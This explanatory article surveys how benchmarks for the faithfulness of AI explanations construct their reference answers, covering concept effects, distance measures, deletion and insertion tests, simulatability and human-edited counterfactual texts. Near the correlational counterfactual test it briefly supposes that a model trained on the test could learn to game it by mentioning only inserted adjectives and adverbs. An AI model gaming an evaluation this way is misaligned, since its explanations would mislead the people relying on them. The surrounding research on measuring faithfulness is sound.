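# How benchmarks for AI explanations construct the reference they score against

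## What is a reference, and why must an explanation benchmark construct one?

An explanation of an AI model's output is a statement about what influenced that output. It can be a set of scores, one for each word or property of the input, or a few sentences, which the model often writes itself. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the output. To find out which explanation methods (the procedures that produce explanations) are faithful, researchers build benchmarks that score each explanation against a right answer, called the reference. They have to construct the reference because nobody knows in advance why a large neural network gave the output it did.

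Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, is given the restaurant review "The pasta was superb and the staff were kind, but the music was deafening." It assigns a probability of 0.2 to negative, 0.3 to neutral and 0.5 to positive. An explanation method ranks food quality as the most important influence on this output. This ranking could be checked in several ways. A reader can judge whether it sounds right, or annotators can underline the words they think decisive. The diner's star ratings could show how much the food mattered to the diner. The only check that involves the classifier is to rewrite the review so that the pasta is bad, run the classifier again and measure how far the three probabilities move.

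### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that language model researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what happened inside the model whose output it is meant to explain. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. The same problem can arise in lending. A US lender that rejects a credit application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the law's wording and purpose both require those reasons to match the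 real basis of the decision, including when a machine learning model made it.

Comparing an explanation with the words that annotators underlined tests its plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model. Suppose the annotators underline "superb" and "kind", but the classifier has learned to rely on "but". An explanation method that correctly reports "but" scores nothing, while one that highlights the most cheerful adjectives in any review, without consulting the classifier, gets full marks. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise leaving human judgement and human labels out of any test of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations wouldn't need them. An explanation method also has to work on the model's mistakes, where human ideas of what the model should have done are a poor guide to what it did.

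Benchmarks commonly compare explanations with a dataset that supplies the answer. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 publications, uses such datasets, with answers that are either annotated by humans or constructed synthetically. They warn that human annotation tends to capture plausibility, and that a truthful explanation of a model with strange reasons will score poorly.

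Measuring whether people work better with the explanations also doesn't show whether the explanations are true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the model when they see highlighted punctuation, and they make better decisions even though every explanation is false.

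There is little evidence on how closely an explanation's plausibility tracks its accuracy in practice. For *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write two explanations per question, one before answering and one after. People rated how plausible each explanation was, and the researchers measured how often a reader of the explanation could correctly infer the model's answers to related questions. Across the four explanations of the same question, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.012. Noisy ratings do not account for this, since the raters' agreement with one another about plausibility was 0.388. Both models have long been superseded. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility, as judged by GPT-4o, and a faithfulness score based on activation patching, which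 copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what they change. The paper urges caution because its sample is small. It also appears to compare whole models, with the larger, instruction-tuned ones scoring high on both scales, whereas Chen and colleagues compared explanations of one question. Both results could hold, because better models may score higher on both measures even if the more convincing of two explanations of one answer is no more likely to be the accurate one.

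Even if plausibility correlated strongly with correctness, it could not serve as the reference, because the cases that matter most are those in which a convincing explanation is wrong. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that when a language model explains people's choices, fluent reasons show only that it can produce reasons. It draws on psychology experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had covertly manipulated.

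### The rule in the data and the rule in the model

The diner's stars can't check the explanation either, because they are evidence of how food quality affects satisfaction, while the explanation was about the classifier. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings researchers give to "ground truth". It can mean the process that generated the data, in which certain features are responsible for the label, or the model's behaviour, in which certain features change the prediction, whether or not the model learned the right relationship. Faithfulness concerns the model's behaviour, so if a model relies on a spurious correlation, a faithful explanation has to report it.

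A network can ignore a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell images of horizontal bars from images of vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. When the researchers switched a bar's colour and left the rest of the image alone, the prediction stayed the same. They then applied TCAV, an explanation method that finds the direction in a network's internal representation that corresponds to a concept and measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that direction. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, which the researchers suggest was probably because of the correlation in the data. A benchmark that took its reference from the data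 would have marked that score as correct.

In less artificial settings, the two rules can be similar and still differ enough to matter. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews that people edited, compared how the same edits changed human star ratings and the predictions of a small language model trained on such ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average and the predicted rating by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42. The paper describes the two sets of numbers as well aligned, and broadly they are. But an explanation stating that good service raised the model's prediction by about one star would have scored well against a reference built from the human ratings, even though it understated the effect by more than 0.4 of a star.

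The same gap makes it unreliable to judge explanations by eye. If a method highlights something odd, either the method has failed or the model relies on something odd, and Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person looking at the result cannot tell which. A sensible-looking explanation is no more reliable, because a faulty method can make a faulty model look sensible.

### Changing one factor

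The remaining option is to change the input and observe the model. An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor, made to see its effects. Researchers who study causality write this as do(C = c'), which means that someone sets the concept C to the value c' instead of waiting for cases where it already has that value. A concept here is any property a person can name and a text can express, such as food quality. A counterfactual is the input as it would have been if one factor had been different, for example the review that the same diner would have written on the same evening if the pasta had been bad.

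Comparing reviews that already exist would be far less work, but confounders would distort the result. A confounder is a factor that influences both the changed concept and the outcome. Suppose one takes the classifier's average output on reviews that praise the food and subtracts its average output on reviews that complain about it. Expensive restaurants tend to have better food, but they also tend to have better service and quieter rooms, so the price level affects food quality and, by other routes, the classifier's output. The difference therefore includes the effects of service and noise as well as food. Goyal and colleagues give the example of street photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. A classifier may recognise bicycles without regard to cars, yet an explanation method that follows correlations can still name cars as a reason. Editing the cars out of the photographs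 shows whether they affect the classifier's output.

A mediator is a factor through which the changed concept influences the outcome. For example, bad pasta may lead a diner to complain, quarrel with the waiter, and then write a sentence about rude staff, so service carries part of the effect of food. Replacing "superb" with "awful" alone measures the effect of food with service held fixed, while letting the quarrel happen measures the whole effect. Both quantities are legitimate and they can differ a good deal, so the builders of a benchmark have to decide which one their reference contains.

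### The concept effect

The change in the explained model's output when a concept's value changes is the concept effect. Goyal and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers, as an average over many images. Write f for the explained model, and let the concept C change from c to c'. The average concept effect is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c)]$$

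where X is a text (or image) from the process that generates such texts, and the symbol E stands for the average over everything the intervention leaves open. It is the same quantity that medical statisticians call an average treatment effect, with the concept in the place of the drug.

An average can hide a lot. If bad food lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.4 in one review and raises it by 0.4 in another, perhaps a sarcastic one, the average effect is zero although the classifier reacted strongly both times. For a claim about one output the individual effect is the relevant quantity. In the notation of Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark whose texts come from a known causal model, it is

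$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x_\varepsilon, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c', \mathcal{E}=\varepsilon)] - f(x_\varepsilon)$$

ε stands for all the other circumstances that went into the text x, such as who the diner was, what else happened that evening, and the diner's habits as a writer. The formula holds these fixed and changes only C and whatever C causes. It still takes an average because the same circumstances could lead to more than one wording.

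Both quantities are theoretical. To estimate them, researchers need pairs of texts, an original x and a counterfactual x'. The individual effect is then one subtraction, and the average effect is the mean over n pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f = f(x') - f(x) \qquad\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{CaCE}}_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x'_i) - f(x_i)\right]$$

Anyone who can run the model can compute f(x) and f(x') once they have both texts. The difficulty is obtaining x', because no diner writes both reviews of the same evening. Goyal and colleagues describe the problem for images. The path from the input to the output can be inspected, but the path from the concepts to the input is the natural process that produces such inputs, and nobody has a full description of it. A person asked to rewrite the review can only guess at the second one, which is why Toker and colleagues call effects estimated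 from human-written counterfactuals approximations of something unobserved.

### Scoring an explanation against the reference

Return to the review. Somebody rewrites it so that the pasta is bad, and the classifier's output moves from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), in the order negative, neutral, positive. The reference effect of the change is the difference, (0.4, 0, −0.4). An explanation method that has not seen the rewritten review now states its own estimate of that effect, and the benchmark needs a number for how far off it is. This number is the error distance, and lower is better. Abraham and colleagues use three versions:

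- L2 distance: the square root of the summed squared differences between the two effects
- cosine distance: one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so 0 for the same direction and 2 for opposite directions
- norm difference: the absolute difference between their lengths

Suppose one explanation estimates the effect as (0.3, 0.1, −0.4). It differs from the reference by 0.1 in two of the three entries, so the L2 distance is √0.02, or about 0.14. The reference has a length of about 0.57 and the estimate about 0.51, so the norm difference is 0.06, and the two point in almost the same direction. Another explanation gives (−0.1, 0, 0.1), which would mean that bad food makes the classifier slightly more favourable. The table adds three more estimates that show what these measures miss.

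| Claimed effect | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, −0.4) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| (−0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.71 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| (0.04, 0, −0.04) | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| (−0.4, 0, 0.4) | 1.13 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Cosine distance measures only direction, so the third claim gets a perfect score even though it understates the effect tenfold. Norm difference measures only size, so it gives a perfect score to the fourth claim, which has the effect exactly backwards. L2 distance depends on both direction and size but doesn't separate the two kinds of error. The first and last claims have the same L2 distance, although one puts some of the effect on the wrong category and the other only exaggerates it. Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three distances, which is 0.08 for the first claim and 1.04 for the second.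 The cosine term makes up almost two thirds of the second claim's total, so this mean penalizes a wrong direction more heavily than a wrong size.

L2 distance and norm difference also assume that the explanation is on the same scale as the model's output. Many explanation methods give importance scores in their own units, so a large distance may reflect only a difference in units. For such methods, Toker and colleagues proposed order-faithfulness, which is based on the condition that any faithful explanation must rank one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect.

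Computing order-faithfulness requires a second concept change. Suppose somebody rewrites the original review again, leaving the pasta alone but making the staff unfriendly, and the reference effect is (0.1, 0.05, −0.15). Subtracting this from the food effect gives (0.3, −0.05, −0.25), with the signs plus, minus, minus. The explanation method's estimates are (0.3, 0.1, −0.4) for food and (0.2, 0, −0.2) for service, so its difference is (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), with the signs plus, plus, minus. Two of the three signs agree, so order-faithfulness is 0.67 for this pair of changes. The benchmark averages this score over all pairs of changes and all texts, and higher is better. If the method had multiplied every estimate by ten, order-faithfulness would still be 0.67, but the L2 distance for food would have risen from 0.14 to 4.55.

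This measure does not check whether the effects themselves are right. Suppose a method claims effects of (−0.1, 0, 0.1) for food and (−0.3, 0.05, 0.25) for service. Both are in the wrong direction, because they imply that bad food and unfriendly staff each make a positive verdict more likely. Subtracting the service effects from the food effects gives (0.2, −0.05, −0.15). All three signs match the reference, so the method gets a perfect score of 1.

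So even with the reference fixed, the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Norm difference, for example, ranks the exactly backwards claim above the nearly correct one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can also happen with three established measures for explanations that score or select parts of an input. Any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They argue that faithfulness is a shared requirement that leaves open what exactly the explanation claims about the model, which changed inputs bear on that claim, and how to add up the results. On this view, two measures may disagree because their designers settled these questions differently, and not necessarily because one is worse at measuring the same quantity. Whoever picks a measure should therefore give a reason that fits the use, such as what a rejected borrower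 needs to know.

### Explanations in prose

Error distance and order-faithfulness apply only to numerical explanations. When a language model writes "I judged this patient to be at risk mainly because of his age", its explanation contains no numbers. Researchers evaluate explanations like this by simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on other inputs.

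An older form of the test shows people an input and the model's explanation, then asks them to predict the model's output for that same input. Chen and colleagues note that the explanation may contain the answer, in which case the test measures nothing, so they ask about changed inputs instead. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is the correct answer.

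A skilled observer could often guess the model's next answer with no explanation at all, so a fair test subtracts what the observer could do unaided. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do this with a second language model as the observer. Their illustration has two patients whose profiles differ only in age. The explained model judges the first patient for heart disease and explains its verdict. The observer sees the first patient, the verdict and the second patient, and predicts the verdict on the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The explained model's actual verdict on the second patient decides which predictions were right. Over many such cases this gives two accuracies, and the score is the gain as a share of the gain that was possible:

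$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.3, a gain of 6 points out of a possible 20. A score of 1 means the explanations made the observer's predictions perfect, 0 means they did not help, and a negative score means they misled the observer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two phases for question answering, changing only the question and keeping the background passage the same.

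In simulatability, the reference is the model's own answer to the changed input. This is as reliable as a reference can be, but how well an observer predicts that answer is imperfect evidence of the explanation's accuracy. The prediction also depends on the observer's own knowledge. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the changed question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't cover. An inaccurate explanation can also improve predictions. If older patients in the test set mostly have higher cholesterol, an explanation that names cholesterol will improve predictions about a model that uses only age, unless some of the input pairs change one without the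 other. And an explanation has to be legible as well as accurate to score well. As Chen and colleagues observe, a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no person could predict anything from it.

### Six ways to obtain the changed input

Whether the explanation consists of scores or sentences, then, the benchmark depends on inputs that differ from the original in a known way, or on some other arrangement that makes the right answer known. Researchers have constructed the reference in six ways:

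- deleting or inserting words
- having people edit the texts
- having language models edit them
- finding suitable pairs in real records
- generating the texts from a known causal model
- planting the answer in the data or building it into the model

Three terms are useful for comparing these benchmarks. The first, realism, is how closely a benchmark's inputs, including any that were changed, resemble those the explained model receives in use. If the builders alter the model itself, realism covers the model too. Realism is hard to maintain with natural data because, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain, removing a feature from a real example usually means replacing it with something else, and the result may be unlike anything the model was trained on. The model's output may then change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the feature is missing.

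Control is how sure the builders can be that the intended factor changed and that nothing else did, except as a result. Goyal and colleagues had complete control over their coloured bars. They also note that some concepts cannot be changed alone, even in principle, for example when adding one concept necessarily removes another.

Each additional reference effect takes money, labour and computing, and the amount depends on how the effect is produced. Running a classifier on one more review takes very little of any of these. Rewriting the review takes much more, because somebody must be paid to rewrite it and others to check that only what it says about the food has changed. Deleting a word needs neither a writer nor a checker. Tests that alter the parts of an input an explanation points to are the second-largest group in the count by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 75 publications.

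## Can deleting or inserting words supply the reference?

A program can delete the words that an explanation marks as important, rerun the explained model and measure how much its output changes. That change serves as the reference. The procedure takes few resources and works on any text, but the edited texts are unrealistic because people rarely write with words missing.

### Deleting the marked words

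DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark made from seven language datasets, defined the two scores that became standard for this test. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the marked words are gone. Sufficiency is the drop when only the marked words remain:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_j(x) - f_j(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_j(x) - f_j(r)$$

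Here x is the text, r is the set of marked words, x∖r is the text without those words, and f_j is the probability that the explained model gives to its original answer, j.

Suppose a classifier gives a restaurant review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.3 without the words the explanation marks, and to 0.8 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Both scores favour the explanation, because a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

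The two scores detect different faults. If a restaurant review contains both "superb" and "delicious", and either word would be enough for the classifier, an explanation that marks only "superb" gets a good sufficiency score but a comprehensiveness score of about zero. An explanation that marks every word does well on both scores but is useless. A benchmark therefore also has to limit how many words count as marked. For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

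DeYoung and colleagues compared three explanation methods with random rankings of the words. On film reviews, comprehensiveness averaged 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random rankings. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words human annotators had marked, so the more plausible method was less faithful by this measure. But LIME has an advantage on this test because it learns from much the same kind of input that the benchmark uses. It runs the model on many altered copies of the text, usually with words deleted, and fits a simple model to the outputs. DeYoung and colleagues themselves called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

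### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting "superb" from the restaurant review leaves "The pasta was and the staff were kind, but the music was deafening." A classifier that learned from complete sentences may lose confidence because the praise is gone or because the grammar is broken, and the score does not distinguish between these causes. Sufficiency tests often keep only a small fraction of the words, which damages the text even more. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that tests should use changed inputs that resemble the training data. A benchmark can get such inputs by finding suitable pairs in real records instead of editing text, or by training the model on damaged inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar.

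Image research shows how large the problem can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a type of network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task, so accuracy fell to 0.5% mainly because the images were unfamiliar to the original network.

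Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), includes retraining in the test. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researchers replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, train new networks on the altered training images and measure accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking.

To check the idea, they made artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would for a good ranking, but with retraining, accuracy held steady until the useless features were gone. When they applied ROAR to three large photo datasets, several popular explanation methods did no better than random rankings.

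Retraining removes one problem but creates another. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the explanations describe the outputs of the original network, not the new one. Suppose a classifier relies on the word "but", and an explanation method correctly reports this. If researchers delete "but" from every review and retrain, the new classifier may learn to rely on "superb" instead and do just as well. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. To deal with such redundant features, Hooker and colleagues remove pixels in increasing amounts, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once the last redundant feature has gone. Even then, the drop measures how much a new network could have learned about the right answer from the removed features, which is closer to the rule in the data than to the rule in the original model.

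*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method always selects the outline of a bird, for example, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped gap, which the network can use to recognise birds. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in the scores, meaning they depend partly on how blurred an importance map is and not only on whether it picks out the right pixels.

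### Different ways of removing words

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) left the model unchanged and instead varied the damage to the text. It tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small and mostly old by 2026 standards. The four English tasks were judging the sentiment of short film-review sentences, judging the sentiment of long film reviews, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two explanation methods ranked the words, one using attention weights and the other using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the model's representation of each word.

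For each text, the researchers kept the top fifth of the words and removed the rest in one of two ways, which they call operators. One operator deletes the words, and the other replaces them with words from other texts in the same dataset, filtered to exclude any that would reveal the answer. Replacement keeps the text at its original length, but the result is still incoherent.

They illustrate the calculation with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives the full phrase a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty input 0.50. Attention marks "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only these words left, the probability is 0.72, so they preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the original signal. If other words fill the gaps, giving "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability is 0.61 and they preserve 39%.

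Neither percentage means much without a comparison, because almost any words that remain preserve something. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeat the calculation with 50 random word sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation made of random words would average about 50%. In the example, the win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement.

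Most of the gaps between the operators were smaller than this. Across the 28 combinations of model and task for attention weights, the published win rates imply a median gap of about 3 percentage points, and only three gaps exceed 20 points. But when the researchers used a win rate of 55% as the threshold for evidence in favor of an explanation, the choice of operator changed the verdict in 5 of the 28 cases. The largest gap was 44 points, for Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task, where attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement.

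That difference also changes which explanation method looks better. For the same model and task, gradients had a win rate of 83.7% with deletion, slightly below attention's, and 83.4% with replacement, almost double attention's. Neither operator always gives higher win rates. On long film reviews, most of the models had higher win rates with replacement, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves so little text.

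A third operator, masking, replaces words with a placeholder. In a small trial with GPT-2 on the short sentences, the win rate for attention was 59.8% with deletion and about 13% with masking. Basu and Chakraborty excluded masking from the main experiment because it makes models like GPT-2 produce degenerate outputs. The decision is reasonable, but it means someone has to judge which responses to damaged text are normal before using the scores.

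Some explanations also did worse than random words. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had win rates below 50%. About half of these were between 45% and 50%, which a method no better than random could get by luck, so "worse than random" is too strong for them. Others were clear failures. In several reviews, the gradient method picked out the word "a" and ignored adjectives such as "gorgeous", and its win rate on those reviews was 0% with both operators.

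Raw deletion scores can hide such failures. In a further experiment, Basu and Chakraborty deleted whole steps from the written reasoning of ten larger models. The raw comprehensiveness score and the win rate led to opposite conclusions in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw score of 0.95 on commonsense questions but a win rate of 19%. Deleting almost anything lowered the model's confidence, so a large drop was not evidence that the explanation identified the right steps.

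The same explanations can have win rates of 86% and 43% under different operators, and both can be accurate, because one concerns the marked words standing alone and the other concerns them among irrelevant words. The explanations are about the role of the marked words among the words that the writer actually chose, which neither win rate measures. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from at least two operators and treating them as bounds, with the gap as a measure of uncertainty. Reporting both is sensible, but the truth may lie outside those bounds, since both operators produce texts that nobody would write. Agreement between operators is stronger evidence than either result alone, though the researchers checked this mostly on easy cases, such as explanations that picked out "a".

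The procedure takes little compute, even with 50 random comparisons per text. Testing one model on 500 texts took about 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

### Inserting a word

Insertion keeps all the original words, so the model loses no information. It also suits prose explanations, which often use words that are not in the input and so give a program nothing definite to delete. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test for such explanations. A program adds a word to the input and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the program searches the model's new explanation for the added word and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the word is missing.

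In one of their examples, a man in a black suit plays an instrument with his symphony orchestra, and the task is to decide whether this fits the sentence "A tall person in a suit." The model outputs "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. The program then changes the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit." The model now outputs "contradiction", which is sensible, since the suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person," doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the label.

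Atanasova and colleagues looked for such words by inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and by training a language model to propose insertions likely to change the answer. They tested versions of T5-base, a small model, that they had trained on explanations written by people. With both kinds of insertion combined, they found unfaithful explanations for 31% to 59% of the inputs, depending on the model and the task.

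These percentages depend on how thoroughly the program searches. For a single model on the sentence-pair task, random words exposed unfaithful explanations for 23% of the inputs, the trained editor for 26%, and the two together for 35%. Atanasova and colleagues therefore warn against reading the figures as estimates of overall unfaithfulness. Comparing two models is fair only if the program searches equally well for words that affect each of them.

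An added word may work indirectly, by making the model pay attention to a different part of the input, and the explanation could then be right to name that part instead. Atanasova and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they assume it is rare and hold that the explanation should mention the word anyway, because the answer changed when the word appeared. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-72B a text about an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model put 99.8% on "neutral". When they changed "building" to "greyish building", it put 93.8% on "entailment" and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Siegel and colleagues count this explanation as unfaithful because it does not mention "greyish", and it gives readers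 no warning that an irrelevant adjective can change the answer. But the test cannot determine whether the model used the adjective as a reason or gave more weight to the sweeping once the adjective was there.

### From yes or no to a correlation

A model can pass the counterfactual test by repeating its whole input in every explanation. The added word then always appears, but the explanations don't show which words mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) closes this loophole with the correlational counterfactual test, which measures how much each insertion changes the model's probabilities, then checks whether explanations mention influential insertions more often than unimportant ones.

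The measure of movement is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If a classifier's output moves from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the distance is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4. Each insertion gets a distance and a mark, which is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between the distances and the marks over all insertions. An explanation that repeats everything earns no credit, because its mark is always 1, whatever the distance.

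The two tests often disagree. Siegel and colleagues (2025) ran both on 75 models and found that the original test accounted for only 9% of the variation in the correlational score. A version of the correlation that records only whether the answer changed, without using probabilities, accounted for 92%. The tests therefore differ mainly because the correlation also counts mentions of words that had no effect, and much less because it measures the model's response more finely.

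But the correlation is also biased, in favour of short explanations. Random adjectives and adverbs seldom change an answer. When Qwen2.5-72B had to identify which of two sentences violates common sense, only 1.4% of the insertions changed its answer. Almost all the inserted words are therefore ones that an explanation should leave out, and mentioning them lowers the score far more than omitting the few that mattered. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher when the researchers asked it for concise explanations than when they asked for comprehensive ones.

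Their formula for the yes-or-no version of the correlation makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a concise explainer mentions 50% of the words that change the answer and 5% of the others, while a thorough explainer mentions 90% and 40%.

| Explainer | Mentions influential words | Mentions other words | Score if 1.4% of insertions change the answer | Score if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 5% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
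| Thorough | 90% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.52 |

Neither explainer's behavior changes in the last two columns. The ranking reverses only because of a change in how often the inserted words matter. As with the deletion operators, a choice by the benchmark's builders determines which explanations look better.

As a remedy, Siegel and colleagues propose asking the model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plot how often explanations of each length mention influential words against how often they mention the others. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It ranges from 0.5, for mentions unrelated to influence, to 1, and it does not depend on how common influential insertions are. Larger models within a family scored higher. The researchers caution that their tasks gave the models no reason to conceal anything. They also note that a model trained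 to do well on the test could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since those are the only words the program inserts.

### When the answer seldom changes

The original yes-or-no test has a different problem when answers rarely change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applied both tests to eight open models that answer questions about images. It used an image editor to remove one object from a photograph and fill in the background, rather than adding a word to the text. An example failed only if the answer changed and the model's explanations for the two images did not mention the object. The score was the share of examples that did not fail, so a model whose answers rarely change can score high even if its explanations never mention the object.

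All eight models scored high, between about 0.86 and 0.96, but an unchanged answer can never count as a failure, and most answers did not change. In a sample of 500 image pairs, removing the object changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer in 9.4% of cases when the model answered first and explained afterwards. It would therefore have scored at least 0.906 on that sample even if it had never mentioned a removed object. Atanasova and colleagues also reported percentages of all inputs, but their search tried many insertions for each input until one changed the answer, so changes were common.

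The correlational scores for the same eight models ranged from 0.09 to 0.32. On one of the two datasets, the average correlation was 0.303 for explanations that the models wrote after answering and 0.200 for reasoning that they wrote before answering. The corresponding yes-or-no averages were much closer, at 0.951 and 0.930.

The researchers also checked how much the editing itself affected the models' answers. They had the editor process the 500 photographs with instructions to preserve everything. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its answer changed in 8.0% of cases, compared with 13.8% when an object was removed. They conclude that editing artefacts alone do not explain the effect of removing objects, and the difference supports this. But 8.0% is more than half of 13.8%, so some explanations may have failed for not mentioning an object that had little to do with the change.

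Even without artefacts, an insertion test checks only the explanation of the altered input, and only for the added word. If a model's explanation correctly identifies the influence of "blue", its explanation for calling the original pair neutral may still be wrong. An extra adjective also doesn't usually change a concept. Deleting "superb" from the restaurant review removes a compliment without making the pasta bad, and putting "greyish" before "pasta" doesn't clearly make the food better or worse. To measure the effect of food quality, somebody has to rewrite the review's description of the food.

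## What do edits written by people measure, and what do they cost?

A person can rewrite a restaurant review so that the pasta is bad and the text still reads like a review. Linguists have long used pairs like this original and its edit. To show that a sound matters in a language, they look for two words that differ only in that sound but have different meanings. In 2019 and 2020, two groups of researchers extended the practice to whole texts, though neither was testing explanations.

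Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, wanted classifiers that rely less on accidental patterns, such as a link between a film's genre and its reviewers' verdicts. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to reverse the verdicts of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives, while others put sarcastic quotation marks around "deep" or raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, little better than guessing between two answers.

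Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made small edits to the test examples of ten datasets, usually to change the right answer. Researchers who knew each dataset well made the edits. Gardner and colleagues advised against hiring crowd workers, because it is hard to explain to outsiders what a dataset is meant to test. They also advised editors not to look at any model's outputs while working, because doing so would make the edits target that model's particular weaknesses. That advice also makes sense for an explanation benchmark, because its pairs have to work for many explained models.

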